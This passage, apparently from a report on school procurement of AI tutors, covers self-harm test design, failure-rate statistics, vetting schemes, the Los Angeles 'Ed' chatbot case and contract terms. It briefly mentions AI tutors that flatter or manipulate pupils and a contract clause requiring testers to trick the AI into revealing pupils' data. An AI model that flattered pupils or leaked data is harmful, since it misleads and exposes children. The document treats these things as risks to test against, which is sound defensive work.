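"Direct a pupil at risk of self-harm to human help" is a good principle, but a vendor can claim to follow it after one successful demonstration. England's education department saw that its standards needed interpreting. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the university and the department asked the public for imagined examples of products that comply, fail or fall in between. A buyer can go further by settling five things in advance.

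Pupils rarely describe a crisis in textbook language, so the test messages should include slang, misspellings, the languages pupils speak at home, and hints such as "nobody would notice if I was gone". Some should come 40 messages into a conversation about fractions, since a model that handles a first message well may still mishandle a late one. The set should also include harmless messages that look alarming, such as a question about why Romeo kills himself.

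The product should stop the lesson, reply kindly, direct the pupil to a trusted adult or a crisis line, and alert a named member of staff. England's standards call for high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale", so the buyer has to set the time limit. The buyer also has to decide what happens at 2 a.m., when nobody at school will read the alert and the reply on the screen may be the only help the pupil gets.

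**The allowed failure rate.** No test can prove a failure rate of zero. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), the English guidance on web filters, acknowledges that no filter is 100% effective and that schools also need supervision. If a product handles *n* varied test messages without a failure, the buyer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such messages is below about 3/*n*. A product with a perfect score on 30 messages could therefore still fail on about one such message in ten. Supporting a claim of less than 1% takes about 300 messages, and they must be varied, because 300 versions of one sentence test little more than that sentence.

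False alarms need a limit too. Suppose pupils in a district have 50,000 conversations with an AI tutor each week, and ten of them involve a real risk. If the product raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest, staff get about 510 alerts, of which ten are real. Staff will soon stop reading the alerts carefully. At 0.1%, they get about 60 alerts, which a counseling team could follow up.

As evidence, the buyer should ask for the transcripts, a log showing when each alert arrived, and the date and model version. A percentage alone doesn't show whether the failures were near misses or disasters.

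The vendor can run the test but shouldn't write the messages or see them beforehand. Child mental health specialists could write them once for a whole consortium. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes outside testers who already do similar work, imitating young users in short and long conversations. The British government is also developing national benchmarks, with scoring criteria, from classroom interactions that teachers help to write.

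Put together, the requirement might read:

> When a pupil's message indicates a risk of self-harm or suicide, the product must stop the task, direct the pupil to a trusted adult or crisis service, and alert the school's named contact within five minutes. It must do so for each of at least 300 varied messages that the buyer chooses and does not show the vendor in advance. It may raise no more than three false alerts in 3,000 ordinary school conversations. It fails if it encourages self-harm or describes a method even once. The vendor must give the buyer all transcripts and repeat the test, with new messages, before changing the underlying model.

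The numbers are a starting point. For example, a buyer might set separate limits for direct statements and vague hints, and accept more misses on the hints.

### A principle that resists testing

The requirement that a product "must not weaken thinking skills" is much harder to check. A harmful reply to a suicidal pupil is visible in a transcript, but a decline in reasoning appears over months, if at all. The teacher, the textbook and the pupil's other software also affect reasoning.

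England regulates behavior that probably matters. A buyer can check whether a tutor withholds answers by posing as a pupil on 200 problems, asking for each solution in the first message, and counting how often the tutor gives it. "Genuine learner attempt" needs a definition first, because pupils will quickly find out whether a random guess counts.

A tutor could pass this test and still do harm by giving such generous hints that the pupil never has to think. A helpful tutor could also fail it, because beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from struggling alone, and the English standards discourage complete worked examples by default. A buyer should therefore treat the rule as a sensible guess about learning that may need revising.

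The direct way to check is a trial. One group of pupils uses the tutor for a term, a similar group doesn't, and both then take a test without AI. The trial needs roughly 1,570 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but worth worrying about. It needs more if it assigns whole classes instead of individual pupils. A district with 2,000 pupils can't do that alone, though a consortium could. The vendor may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

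A district shouldn't ask a vendor to promise that its product won't weaken thinking, because vendors can't know this and dishonest ones will sign anyway. The district can instead require that the product give hints before answers, and that the vendor provide usage data and cooperate with a shared trial. It can also keep the right to stop using the product if pupils do worse.

### Outcomes or instructions

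In the 2025 version, the department told vendors that the document focused on outcomes and did "not prescribe specific approaches". The department dropped that sentence in 2026, and the new sections contain many specific instructions, including some about the use of the word "I".

Instructions suit buyers with few staff, because anyone can check in ten minutes whether a tutor has a cartoon face or a time limit. Instructions are also harder for a vendor to dispute than words like "robust" and "sufficient", which appear throughout the standards without numbers. But they commit buyers to today's guesses about what makes a product safe. A tutor that never says "I think" could still be manipulative, and a vendor with a better way to prevent dependence would have to use the prescribed one as well.

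An outcome standard leaves the vendor free to find the best method, but its value depends on how well the outcome is measured. On balance, buyers should set measured outcomes where failures appear quickly in a transcript, as with self-harm and harmful content. They should use instructions where the harm is slow or hard to measure, as with dependence and thinking skills, and review those instructions every year. Buyers can also use instructions to require simple mechanisms. For example, England requires a product to confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before activation. This takes a minute to check, and without those details an alert may not reach anyone.

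### When the behavior comes from the model developer

England's Department for Education acknowledges that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain", often by the model developer, but it makes the vendor that deals with schools responsible for assuring that they are met. Whether the vendor can do this depends on the requirement.

A vendor controls everything it builds around the model. It can add time limits, remove the avatar, send alerts, screen messages to and from the model, and instruct the model to give hints. It can meet most of the self-harm requirement this way, even if the model is mediocre. It has much less control over habits that come from the model's training, such as flattery or false confidence. It can instruct the model to avoid them, test whether that works, and switch models if it doesn't, but it can't retrain another company's model at will.

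In *Purple Mash AI*, the British company 2Simple rates its own product as "aligned" with the filtering standard, based on both ChatGPT-5 and 2Simple's own moderation. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT-5, 2Simple's earlier test results may no longer hold.

Some of the Maryland demands have the same problem. Prince George's County asks for the sources of training data and clear documentation of how models reach particular recommendations. Developers usually describe their training data only in outline, and nobody can yet fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer. A small vendor that signs the form as written may be promising information it cannot get. The district would do better to ask for the model's name and version, the developer's published safety documents, and the vendor's own test results for the finished product. A vendor can supply all of these if the developer tells it when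 the model changes.

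## Testing products before purchase

A district that gets test results from a vendor still has to decide how far to trust them. Vetting means any check of a product before purchase, however long it takes. The easiest checks show what a vendor is willing to put in writing, while finding out what the product does takes the most work. That work is harder to skip with AI, because a chatbot composes its answers during use and no reviewer can read them all in advance.

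### Six kinds of check

The table lists the common checks in order of how directly they show a product's behavior. The costs are rough estimates for one product, with staff time at $75 an hour.

| Check | What it can reveal | Cost to the buyer | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which promises the vendor will sign | Minutes | Whether the promises are true |
| Questionnaire | Gaps the vendor admits, such as having no plan for a data breach | 2 to 4 hours, up to $300 | Mistaken or optimistic answers |
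| Certificate or badge | That the product once passed somebody else's check | Minutes | Whatever that check left out, and later changes |
| Document review | Missing or contradictory policies; outdated security reports | 1 to 3 days, $600 to $1,800 | Practice that differs from policy |
| Inspection of data traffic | Which companies receive pupils' data from the device | 2 to 5 days, $1,200 to $3,000 | Transfers between the vendor and other companies; the quality of answers |
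| Live testing | How the AI answers pupils | About 100 hours, $7,500 | Data handling; the vendor's finances; slow effects on learning |

A vendor's attestation proves little, but it makes a false statement easier to hold against the vendor later. A questionnaire works better if it asks for facts instead of assurances. A vendor can easily answer yes to "Do you test your security?" but will find it harder to bluff when asked "Who last tried to break into your system, and on what date?" A badge's reliability depends on the check required to earn it, and a teacher who sees one on a website usually can't tell what that check was.

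To inspect data traffic, a technician logs in to the product with a made-up pupil's account and records what the device sends and receives. The recording might show that a reading app sends pupils' names to an advertising company. This method has a serious gap for AI products, because nothing on the device shows what the vendor's server added to a message before passing it to the model developer, or which country the message went to next. To find out, the buyer needs the vendor's server logs or source code.

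Of the six checks, only live testing shows how an AI tutor replies to a frightened child. But a tutor could give 300 excellent replies while sending each pupil's full record to a server abroad, so neither kind of technical test can replace the other.

No district can do all this for every product. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told The Markup that some uses of AI, such as grading or predicting which pupils will drop out, deserve a high-risk label. Districts could reasonably send every vendor a questionnaire and reserve the technical tests for products that hold sensitive data, talk with pupils or judge them.

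A district also has to know that it is buying AI. San Diego's school board approved a contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin without discussion, in a single vote that also covered more than 70 other items. The contract included a tool that suggests grades for pupils' writing. Board members reportedly learned this only the following year, after a teacher told reporters that the tool saved her time but sometimes gave the wrong grade.

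### How Australia and New Zealand share the work

Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S), the Australian and New Zealand scheme, has vetted products for schools since 2019, so that each school doesn't have to. Education Services Australia's *About the ST4S Assessment* describes most of the process:

1. **Readiness check.** The vendor answers a first set of questions about its own product, either on its own initiative or because a school or education authority invited it. It can try again until the result is satisfactory.
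2. **Prioritization.** A working group of security and privacy specialists decides which products to assess first. It considers how widely local schools use a product, whether an authority plans to buy it, and whether it or a similar product has recently had an incident.
3. **Assessment.** The vendor completes a more detailed questionnaire, attests that its answers are true, and supplies documents to support some of them. The scheme's staff then analyze and validate the answers.
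4. **Repair.** Staff go through the results with the vendor and settle anything unclear. When the scheme introduced its AI criteria, it gave vendors extra time to fix faults, according to Education Services Australia (2024).
5. **Rating.** The scheme sends the result to the education authorities, which can pass it on to their schools.
6. **Badge.** A vendor can apply for a badge if its product is rated "low risk", "medium risk" or "use responsibly". Education Services Australia's *ST4S Product Badge Program* adds that the product must not contain advertising or use data for marketing, although vendors can ask for an exemption.
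7. **Yearly recheck.** To keep the badge, the vendor must complete a readiness check or a full assessment at least once a year.

This is much better than a bare attestation because specialists read the answers and can ask for proof, but it still depends mainly on what vendors report about themselves. The New Zealand Ministry of Education describes the ratings as an expert review of a vendor's self-assessment. Vendors also run the required AI tests themselves, and the published process has no step in which the scheme's staff try to provoke a bad answer. The yearly recheck is even weaker because a vendor can satisfy it with the readiness check.

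New Zealand recommends that schools use the results, while the Australian state of Victoria requires it. Under a policy last updated in February 2024, the Victorian Department of Education requires its schools to look up the rating before they buy, renew or start using any outside product that handles personal or other important data. They may not adopt or renew a product rated "high" risk or "non-compliant", and if they already use one, they have 12 months to switch to a safer product. Schools have until the end of 2028 to list all the software they use and check it against the ratings.

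Victoria also bars products listed as "non-participating". This gives vendors a strong reason to cooperate, because they lose as many sales in the state by refusing an assessment as by failing one. An American vendor that refuses a district's privacy terms risks only a "Declined" entry in a registry, which other districts can ignore.

The Victorian rule has two weaknesses. First, a school can use a product that ST4S hasn't assessed if it asks the department for an assessment, so it may have built a year of lessons on the product before a bad result arrives. Second, the scheme has added areas of risk over time, so some older reports mark child safety as "not yet assessed". Because schools must go by the overall rating, a product could be acceptable under the policy without having been checked for child safety.

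### When auditors compare paper with practice

A questionnaire would be enough if vendors' documents reliably described their products. The EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, tested whether they did for ten platforms widely used in the United Kingdom. Between September and December 2025, its auditors read each vendor's documents, inspected the technology, walked through the system and examined how the company was organized. They then compared the vendor's claims with what they observed.

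The vendors generally had policies but often could not show that they followed them. Several platforms processed children's data without evidence of basic protections, such as security testing or working child safeguards. Some vendors could not produce a complete data protection impact assessment, the study of risks to people's data that the law requires before high-risk processing. Rules for AI features were often missing or lacked detail.

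The auditors concluded that a product with convincing paperwork may lack working safeguards, and that a technically sound product may have poor governance. A buyer who relies on documents can therefore accept a bad product or reject a good one.

This evidence is useful, but it comes from a small study. The institute told Parliament that it found these faults in "multiple" or "several" cases without giving a number for each, so readers can't calculate how often paperwork is misleading. A vendor that fails to prove it has a safeguard may still have one. The institute also runs an audit program and recommends more independent audits, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

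It didn't name the ten vendors, citing legal and market sensitivity. A school that uses one of these platforms therefore can't act on the findings. A consortium that commissioned its own audits could avoid this by making vendors agree beforehand that every member will see the results.

### What 300 good answers prove

If a consortium tests an AI tutor with 300 independent conversations in which a pupil seems to be at risk of self-harm, and the tutor handles all of them properly, it could still be failing fairly often.

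If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 good results in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. A tutor that fails 1% of such conversations would therefore pass the test by luck about 5% of the time. The 3/*n* rule is based on this reasoning, and here it puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. If pupils have 2,000 high-risk conversations with the tutor in a year, as many as 20 could go wrong. To bring that down to two, the consortium would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

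A good product can also fail the test. A tutor that fails only once in 1,000 conversations has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. Its vendor would reasonably ask for another try, but unlimited retries would let weak products through. A tutor with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing any one test and a 53% chance of passing at least one of three.

The solution is to add the attempts together. One failure in 600 conversations supports an upper bound of about 0.8% on the failure rate, which may be good enough. But if the vendor changed the product after the first attempt, the earlier conversations no longer count.

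**Similar messages.** The calculation assumes that each conversation is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the testers instead wrote 30 situations and worded each one in ten ways. The usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wordings per situation and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten wordings and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 conversations provide only as much evidence as about 55 separate ones. The upper bound rises to 5.5%, or 110 failures in 2,000 conversations.

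A test without failures gives no information about ρ, so the buyer would have to guess it. Writing 300 different situations avoids most of the problem.

Test results can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model or the vendor rewrites the instructions it gives the model. Stephen Aguilar therefore told The Markup that evaluation has to be continuous.

Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive, but a smaller one can catch a serious decline. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, a test of 100 new messages has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The buyer could run the smaller test after each update and repeat the full test once a year or whenever the smaller one finds a problem.

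### Why districts should test together

If each of the 300 conversations takes ten minutes to write and ten minutes to review, the test takes 100 hours and costs $7,500. The districts RFP SchoolWatch counted spent an average of about $6,000 on all their AI tools in six months, so for most of them, testing one product properly would cost more than buying it.

Five hundred districts that each ran this test would spend $3.75 million in total. If they shared one test, each would pay $15. A full test every three months would cost each district $60 a year per product. A vendor is also more likely to fix a fault that 500 customers have seen.

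A mistake in shared testing affects every member. If the testers forget to include Spanish, no district will learn that the tutor misses warnings in Spanish. Vendors could also tune their products to the test messages if the same ones are used for too long. The consortium should replace its messages regularly and let members suggest situations their own pupils have been in.

Each district still has to check its own setup, including where alerts go. A staff member can test the alerts in a few minutes by logging in as a fictional pupil, typing a worrying message and seeing who receives the alert.

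A small classroom trial is a useful last step, because pupils do things that testers don't expect. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, recommended trying a tool with a small group, collecting feedback from the people who will use it and then inviting public comment. The trial should follow the safety tests, so that pupils aren't the ones who discover the dangerous failures.

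### Los Angeles and the chatbot "Ed"

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, is the best-known example of a district that regretted buying AI. It wanted an assistant that would answer pupils' and parents' questions about grades, attendance and buses in many languages, and refer pupils who were falling behind to support. The district told reporters that no such product existed, so it had to have one built.

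The Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) held a competitive tender and considered three companies, AllHere, Afirma and Kokomo 24/7, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. The winner, AllHere, was a Boston startup known mainly for sending automated text messages to families, for example when a pupil missed school. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* described its experience with AI as limited. The contract was worth $6.2 million and dated from July 1, 2023, according to Seshadri. Its term was five years. The district would own the chatbot and receive a 2% royalty if AllHere sold it to other districts, which gave LAUSD a financial interest in the product's success.

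Superintendent Alberto Carvalho introduced the chatbot, an animated sun called Ed, on March 20, 2024. He said that 55,000 pupils in 101 schools would have it immediately. According to later accounts, it went to a sample of pupils and parents at each of a small number of schools.

Within three months, AllHere had run short of money and furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees. The district turned the chatbot off on June 14, 2024, because AllHere's staff had been monitoring some of its answers and no longer could. By then the district had paid about $3 million. It stopped payment on another invoice and maintains that it received what it paid for. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, found that claim difficult to confirm.

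#### The whistleblower's claims

Chris Whiteley had been AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. In Keierleber's *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (2024), he made several claims about Ed:

- It included pupils' personal information in every prompt, even when the question had nothing to do with it.
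- If a mother of ten asked about one child's timetable, it processed data on all ten.
- It shared personal information with other companies unnecessarily.
- It sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Australia.

Whiteley gave reporters source code that showed processing on foreign servers. He said these practices broke the district's own privacy rules.

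The district's contract with AllHere had strong protections for pupils' data. Young (2024), who obtained the contract for *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?*, reports that it made all project data the district's exclusive property and required AllHere to delete pupils' information on request. The district also said that AllHere could not store pupils' data outside the United States without permission. Carvalho told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the contract had specific language against some of the alleged shortcuts. If Whiteley is right, AllHere's software violated the terms from the start.

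The district's inspector general interviewed Whiteley in July 2024, and Carvalho promised that a task force would report in about three months. By March 2026 the task force had published nothing, and the inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 didn't mention AllHere.

#### The criminal cases

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The indictment alleges that she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). It also alleges that she claimed customers AllHere didn't have, including the New York City and Atlanta school systems. She pleaded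 not guilty, and the case was still pending in March 2026.

On February 25, 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office. Blume, Winton and Mejia reported in *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (2026) that people who had seen the warrant said it concerned AllHere. The school board put Carvalho on leave two days after the search, and he resigned in June. He has denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned.

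LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026) revealed that the board had been about to vote on firing Carvalho. Among many other allegations, the board accused him of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinners while the district was choosing a vendor. His lawyers called the board's letter a "political hit job" and said the district's own investigation had found no evidence that he broke federal law in his dealings with any vendor.

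#### Which checks would have helped

| Problem or allegation | Check that could have exposed it | Best time |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with AI or with connecting school data systems | Technical review of the bid by an outside specialist | Before choosing a vendor |
| Weak finances and false claims about customers | Audited accounts; calls to the customers named | Before choosing a vendor, then yearly |
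| Contacts between officials and a bidder | Declarations of gifts and meetings | During the tender |
| Pupils' data in every prompt; servers abroad | Inspection of server logs and source code, using fictional pupils | Before launch |
| Monitoring that depended on a failing company's staff | Asking who does the monitoring and who would replace them | Before launch |
| No evidence that the chatbot helped pupils | A small trial with published results | Before expanding |

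The inexperience was the easiest problem to spot. Michael Feldstein, an education technology consultant, told Young that gathering data from many school systems is known to be the hard part of such projects, and guessed that it could cost ten times what AllHere was being paid. James Wiley, a market researcher, read the contract and noticed that it didn't mention some of the data the chatbot would need. Experts interviewed by Education Week (2024) said the district hadn't clearly defined the problem it wanted to solve and had set too ambitious a timetable. A specialist could have raised these objections after reading the documents for a day or two.

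The finances would have been harder to check. The district said it had seen no warning signs, and a senior official defended the choice by citing favorable press coverage. But professional investors also seem to have missed the problem. Keierleber (2024) reported in *The key investors who once touted L.A. Schools' failed $6M AI chatbot* that AllHere's assurances gave one investment firm a false impression during its annual assessment, shortly before the collapse. Prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin created a fake email account for the company's financial consultant and used it to send false documents. Phoning supposed customers is a better safeguard against that kind of deception than reading accounts. If AllHere gave Los Angeles the same customer list it allegedly gave investors, a call to New York would have shown that the list was false.

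Recording the traffic from a pupil's laptop would probably have missed the alleged data problems, because they arose after the data reached AllHere. An inspector with access to the server could have found them quickly by creating a fictional family with several children, asking about one child's bus, and reading the prompt that AllHere's software sent out.

The district could not have tested Ed's answers before signing, because Ed did not exist yet. In that case, a buyer can pay for a small prototype first and commit to the rest only if it passes. Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania suggested to Young that schools put $10,000 into each of five teacher-led projects instead of making one multimillion-dollar bet. The five projects would have cost less than 2% of what Los Angeles paid AllHere.

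According to *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024), the district also received a free warning from Whiteley, who was emailing officials in the weeks before AllHere collapsed about how the chatbot handled pupils' data. He said he went to the press because nobody responded. Any district can assign one official to answer such messages.

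## Writing requirements into the contract

Los Angeles had good privacy terms in its contract with AllHere, but it took a former AllHere engineer to report that the chatbot was allegedly breaking them. To avoid relying on luck like this, a district can put each clause through four tests before it signs:

1. The buyer can see a breach. Two people with the same facts would agree on whether the vendor had complied.
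2. Someone must produce evidence. The clause names who delivers what and by when, so the district doesn't have to suspect a problem first.
3. A stated consequence follows, such as a withheld payment or a feature switched off.
4. The buyer can afford to use the clause. A district that pays $6,000 for a product won't spend $50,000 on a lawsuit about it.

### Making a weak clause strong

Vendors often promise "industry-standard safeguards", and even advice written for schools uses similar wording. *Procurement Benchmarks for AI in K-12 Education*, by the nonprofit Opportunity Labs and F3 Law, has a sample clause that requires "adequate data security measures, consistent with industry standards and technology best practices".

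This clause fails all four tests. Lawyers can argue about what is "adequate", and AI products are so new that few settled standards exist for them. The vendor doesn't have to hand anything over. The clause sets no consequence for a breach, so the district would need a security expert and a lawyer to enforce it. The guide recommends audits by an auditor the district chooses, but leaves them out of the sample clause. Its sample clause on safety is just as weak, because it provides only that the vendor "may be responsible" for paying for a remedy after an incident.

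A stronger version might read:

> The vendor must encrypt pupils' data and follow the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. By August 1 each year, it must send the buyer a report by an independent tester who has tried to break into the product, including by tricking the AI into revealing another pupil's data. Within 14 days, the vendor must fix any flaw the tester rates critical and send the buyer proof. If the report or the proof is late, the buyer owes no fees for the days it is late. After 30 days, the buyer may end the contract and receive a refund for the unused months.

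A district needs no technical expertise to see that a report is late, and it can enforce the clause by withholding payment. This works best if the district pays monthly or quarterly, since a district that has paid for the whole year has nothing left to withhold.

The sample requirement on self-harm, with its 300 test messages, already passes the first two tests. To pass the others, it needs a consequence for failure. For example, the vendor could have to switch off pupils' access within 24 hours and refund the fees until the product passes.

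### What the NDPA provides and omits

Version 2.2 of the National Data Privacy Agreement covers some of what an AI contract needs, mostly the parts about data.

| Clause | What version 2.2 provides | What an AI contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The vendor may use student data only to provide the listed services or follow the district's instructions | A list of the AI features that may use the data |
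| AI training | No mention of AI; the vendor may improve its products with de-identified data | A ban that covers de-identified data and the model developer |
| Subprocessors | They must protect the data at least as strictly as the vendor does | Their names, and notice before the vendor changes them |
| Model and feature changes | The district has 30 days to object to added products | Notice when the model inside an existing product changes |
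| Test evidence | None | Results and transcripts from tests of the AI's behavior |
| Audits | A yearly security report, with redactions | Checks of the AI's behavior; a right to share reports with other districts |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours after the vendor confirms a data breach | Notice of harmful answers and missed alerts |
| Deletion | Within 60 days of a request or of termination | Written proof, including from the developer |
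| Liability limits | None | Who pays for which harm, and up to what amount |
| Cure period | None | Time to repair minor breaches |
| Termination | Either side may end the contracts over any breach | A refund, and help with moving to another product |

California's alliance has tried to fill part of the gap with California IT in Education's *AI Addendum* (2024), a form on which a vendor ticks boxes to show which kinds of AI it uses, for what purposes and with which student data. The form helps a district learn what it is buying, but it contains no ban, test or remedy, so a vendor can disclose a bad practice and still comply. A newer union-backed text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard MOA* (2026), is about AI throughout.

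#### Training on pupils' data

The NDPA's rule on permitted uses probably bars training on named pupils' essays. But version 2.2 lets a vendor remove the details that identify pupils and use the rest to develop and improve its products, even after the contract ends. This seems to allow the vendor to train its next tutor on de-identified conversations. Conversations are also hard to de-identify, because pupils write about their families, teams and towns.

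A district can close this gap by banning the use of pupils' data, "including de-identified data", to train any AI model. It may still want to let the vendor review transcripts to fix faults in the product the district uses, since this benefits pupils.

A ban on training models with pupils' data is hard to verify because nobody outside the vendor can see what went into a model. The best available evidence is a yearly statement signed by one of the vendor's officers, which an auditor can check against its records. The ban also matters for deletion, because a vendor that deletes a pupil's essays can't easily remove their influence from a model it has already trained on them.

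#### Whether duties reach the model developer

Under the NDPA, a vendor must hold its subprocessors to terms at least as strict as its own, but version 2.2 doesn't require the vendor to name them or tell the district when it replaces one. The vendor's contract with a subprocessor can also be a click-through agreement, which the vendor accepts on the subprocessor's website without negotiating.

This can leave a vendor with promises it can't keep. Suppose a tutoring company builds its product on OpenAI's models and has promised districts notice within 72 hours of confirming a breach. OpenAI (2025) promises its customers notice only "without undue delay" in its standard data processing addendum. If OpenAI takes ten days to report a breach, the tutoring company may not be at fault, but the district still learns of the breach late. The district can't enforce OpenAI's terms itself, because OpenAI's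 services agreement gives third parties no rights.

The district should therefore make the vendor as responsible for the developer's failures as for its own. It should also require the vendor to name the developer and give 30 days' notice before changing developers. Vendors can't easily call this unreasonable, because OpenAI gives its customers 30 days to object to a new subprocessor and refunds them if the objection leads to termination.

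#### Incidents and audits

The NDPA's 72-hour deadline starts when the vendor confirms a breach, so a vendor can investigate for six weeks before confirming one and still comply. A better clause would start the deadline when the vendor has good reason to suspect a breach, and would let the vendor send a short warning first and the details later.

A "data breach" under the NDPA means unauthorized access to student data, so the term doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a pupil advice on starving herself. An AI contract needs a second category, "safety incident", with examples such as encouraging self-harm, having a sexual conversation with a pupil, and failing to send an alert. The same notice deadline can apply to both.

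Under version 2.2, a district must give ten days' notice and sign a confidentiality agreement to see the yearly security report. If districts sign separately, they may not be free to warn each other. A consortium can solve this by having the agreement cover all its members.

A right to send in an auditor is stronger in principle, but small districts can rarely afford to use it. Even the modest technical inspection and live test described earlier would cost about $9,000. A fair compromise is for the buyer to pay for the first audit and for the vendor to reimburse the buyer if the auditor finds a serious breach.

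#### Liability, cure and termination

The NDPA has no liability cap (a limit on what one side must pay the other if something goes wrong) and no clause that makes a vendor pay for harm. Its only sentence on costs lets the vendor ask the district to pay the vendor's costs if the district caused a breach.

The service agreement still governs whatever the NDPA doesn't cover, so the vendor's own liability cap normally applies. Suppose a district pays $6,000 a year for a product, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and a breach exposes data on 5,000 pupils. If notifying families and monitoring for fraud costs $10 per pupil, the total is $50,000, and the district pays at least $44,000 of it.

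Contracts often exclude "special" or "incidental" damages. Druckerman and Green (2025) warn in *Drowning in DPAs* that this can exclude the costs of a data breach, and suggest listing those costs in the contract as "direct" damages. They also describe "super-caps", which are higher liability limits for particular kinds of harm. For a cheap product, a cap set at a fixed sum such as $250,000 protects a district better than one set at a multiple of a small fee.

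The NDPA has no cure period, so either party may leave the contract as soon as the other breaches any term. But a district is unlikely to drop its reading program in October because a vendor answered a request one day late.

A cure period gives the buyer an option between ignoring a breach and ending the contract. Thirty days is reasonable for a late report but far too long for a tutor that encourages self-harm, which the vendor should switch off first and then repair. Some breaches, such as selling pupils' data, cannot be cured and should allow the buyer to terminate immediately. The contract should also end the right to a cure after repeated breaches, so that a careless vendor cannot use it indefinitely.

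### OpenAI's own agreement

OpenAI has its own student data privacy agreement, which a district signed in December 2025. It is an attachment to a longer services agreement, which contains many of the most important terms.

| | NDPA version 2.2 | OpenAI's student agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | Schools and vendors, through a consortium | OpenAI |
| Who may change it | Both sides must sign, but the vendor may add products if the district doesn't object | Both sides must sign, but OpenAI alone may change the security measures |
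| Audit rights | A yearly security report on request | None in the form; the services agreement offers audit reports once a year |
| Notice of a breach | Within 72 hours of confirmation | "Without undue delay" |
| Remedies | Termination for any breach | Mainly in the services agreement: termination for a serious breach that OpenAI doesn't repair in 30 days |
| Liability | No clause | No clause; the services agreement caps it at 12 months' fees |
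| Disputes | Courts in the district's county | Services agreement: private arbitration |

The last four rows favor OpenAI, and the definitions in its form favor it further. The form counts an exposure of student data as a "security incident" only if it results from OpenAI's failure to follow its own security measures. If hackers get in even though OpenAI followed every measure, this clause doesn't require notice, although privacy law or another part of the contract may. OpenAI may also weaken those measures. The district can then terminate, but only within five business days of the update, and the form doesn't require OpenAI to announce the update.

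The services agreement in the table dates from May 2025. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same arbitration rule and 12-month cap in the newer terms. For the free ChatGPT for Teachers, OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) limit liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. A district that pays nothing could recover at most $100, to the extent the law allows that limit.

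OpenAI's terms are clearer than the NDPA on one point about AI training. The services agreement bars OpenAI from using a customer's content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. But the student agreement lets OpenAI use de-identified data for any purpose that privacy laws allow, and it overrides the services agreement where the two conflict. A district should ask for a sentence confirming that the ban also covers de-identified data.

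Andrea Claver of the EDSAFE AI Alliance, which helps states and districts write AI policies, would advise against signing OpenAI's form at all. In *Strategic AI Governance and Vendor Evaluation*, Claver's "no gos" include arbitration and signing a vendor's data agreement instead of the district's own. This is good advice for a district with alternatives, but a small one may have to choose between the vendor's form and no product.

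OpenAI has accepted other terms. Its January 2025 contract with California State University, in which OpenAI negotiated with a large buyer, includes:

- a ban on training any company's AI models on the university's content
- notice within 72 hours of becoming aware of unauthorized access to data
- full repayment of the university's costs after such an incident
- 60 days' notice before OpenAI weakens its security
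- an exception to the liability cap for breaches of confidentiality.

OpenAI gave up a good deal on data but far less on how its product behaves. The university is still solely responsible for judging whether ChatGPT's answers are accurate and appropriate.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* announced signed general offers under the NDPA in 16 states and a separate agreement for California. Ordinary districts in those 16 states can now countersign the buyers' form instead of OpenAI's. They should first read Exhibit H, which contains any negotiated changes and overrides the standard clauses. The $100 liability limit probably still applies, since the NDPA has no liability clause to replace it.

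### When the product changes after signature

A district can read a textbook before paying for it and know that the text won't change, but an AI tutor can behave differently from one day to the next under the same name and contract.

When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in February 2026, even existing conversations switched to GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model from ChatGPT consumer app*. Customers of ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots for another seven weeks. After that, a school that had tested one of those chatbots would have had results for a model the chatbot could no longer use.

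Ordinary contract terms hardly address changes to the model. The NDPA's 30-day window applies when a vendor adds a product or starts using new kinds of data. A vendor that replaces the model inside a listed product without collecting new kinds of data doesn't seem to owe the district any notice. In its services agreement, OpenAI promises notice only if an update "materially reduces" functionality, which wouldn't cover a more capable model that flatters pupils more.

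Buyers have three main options.

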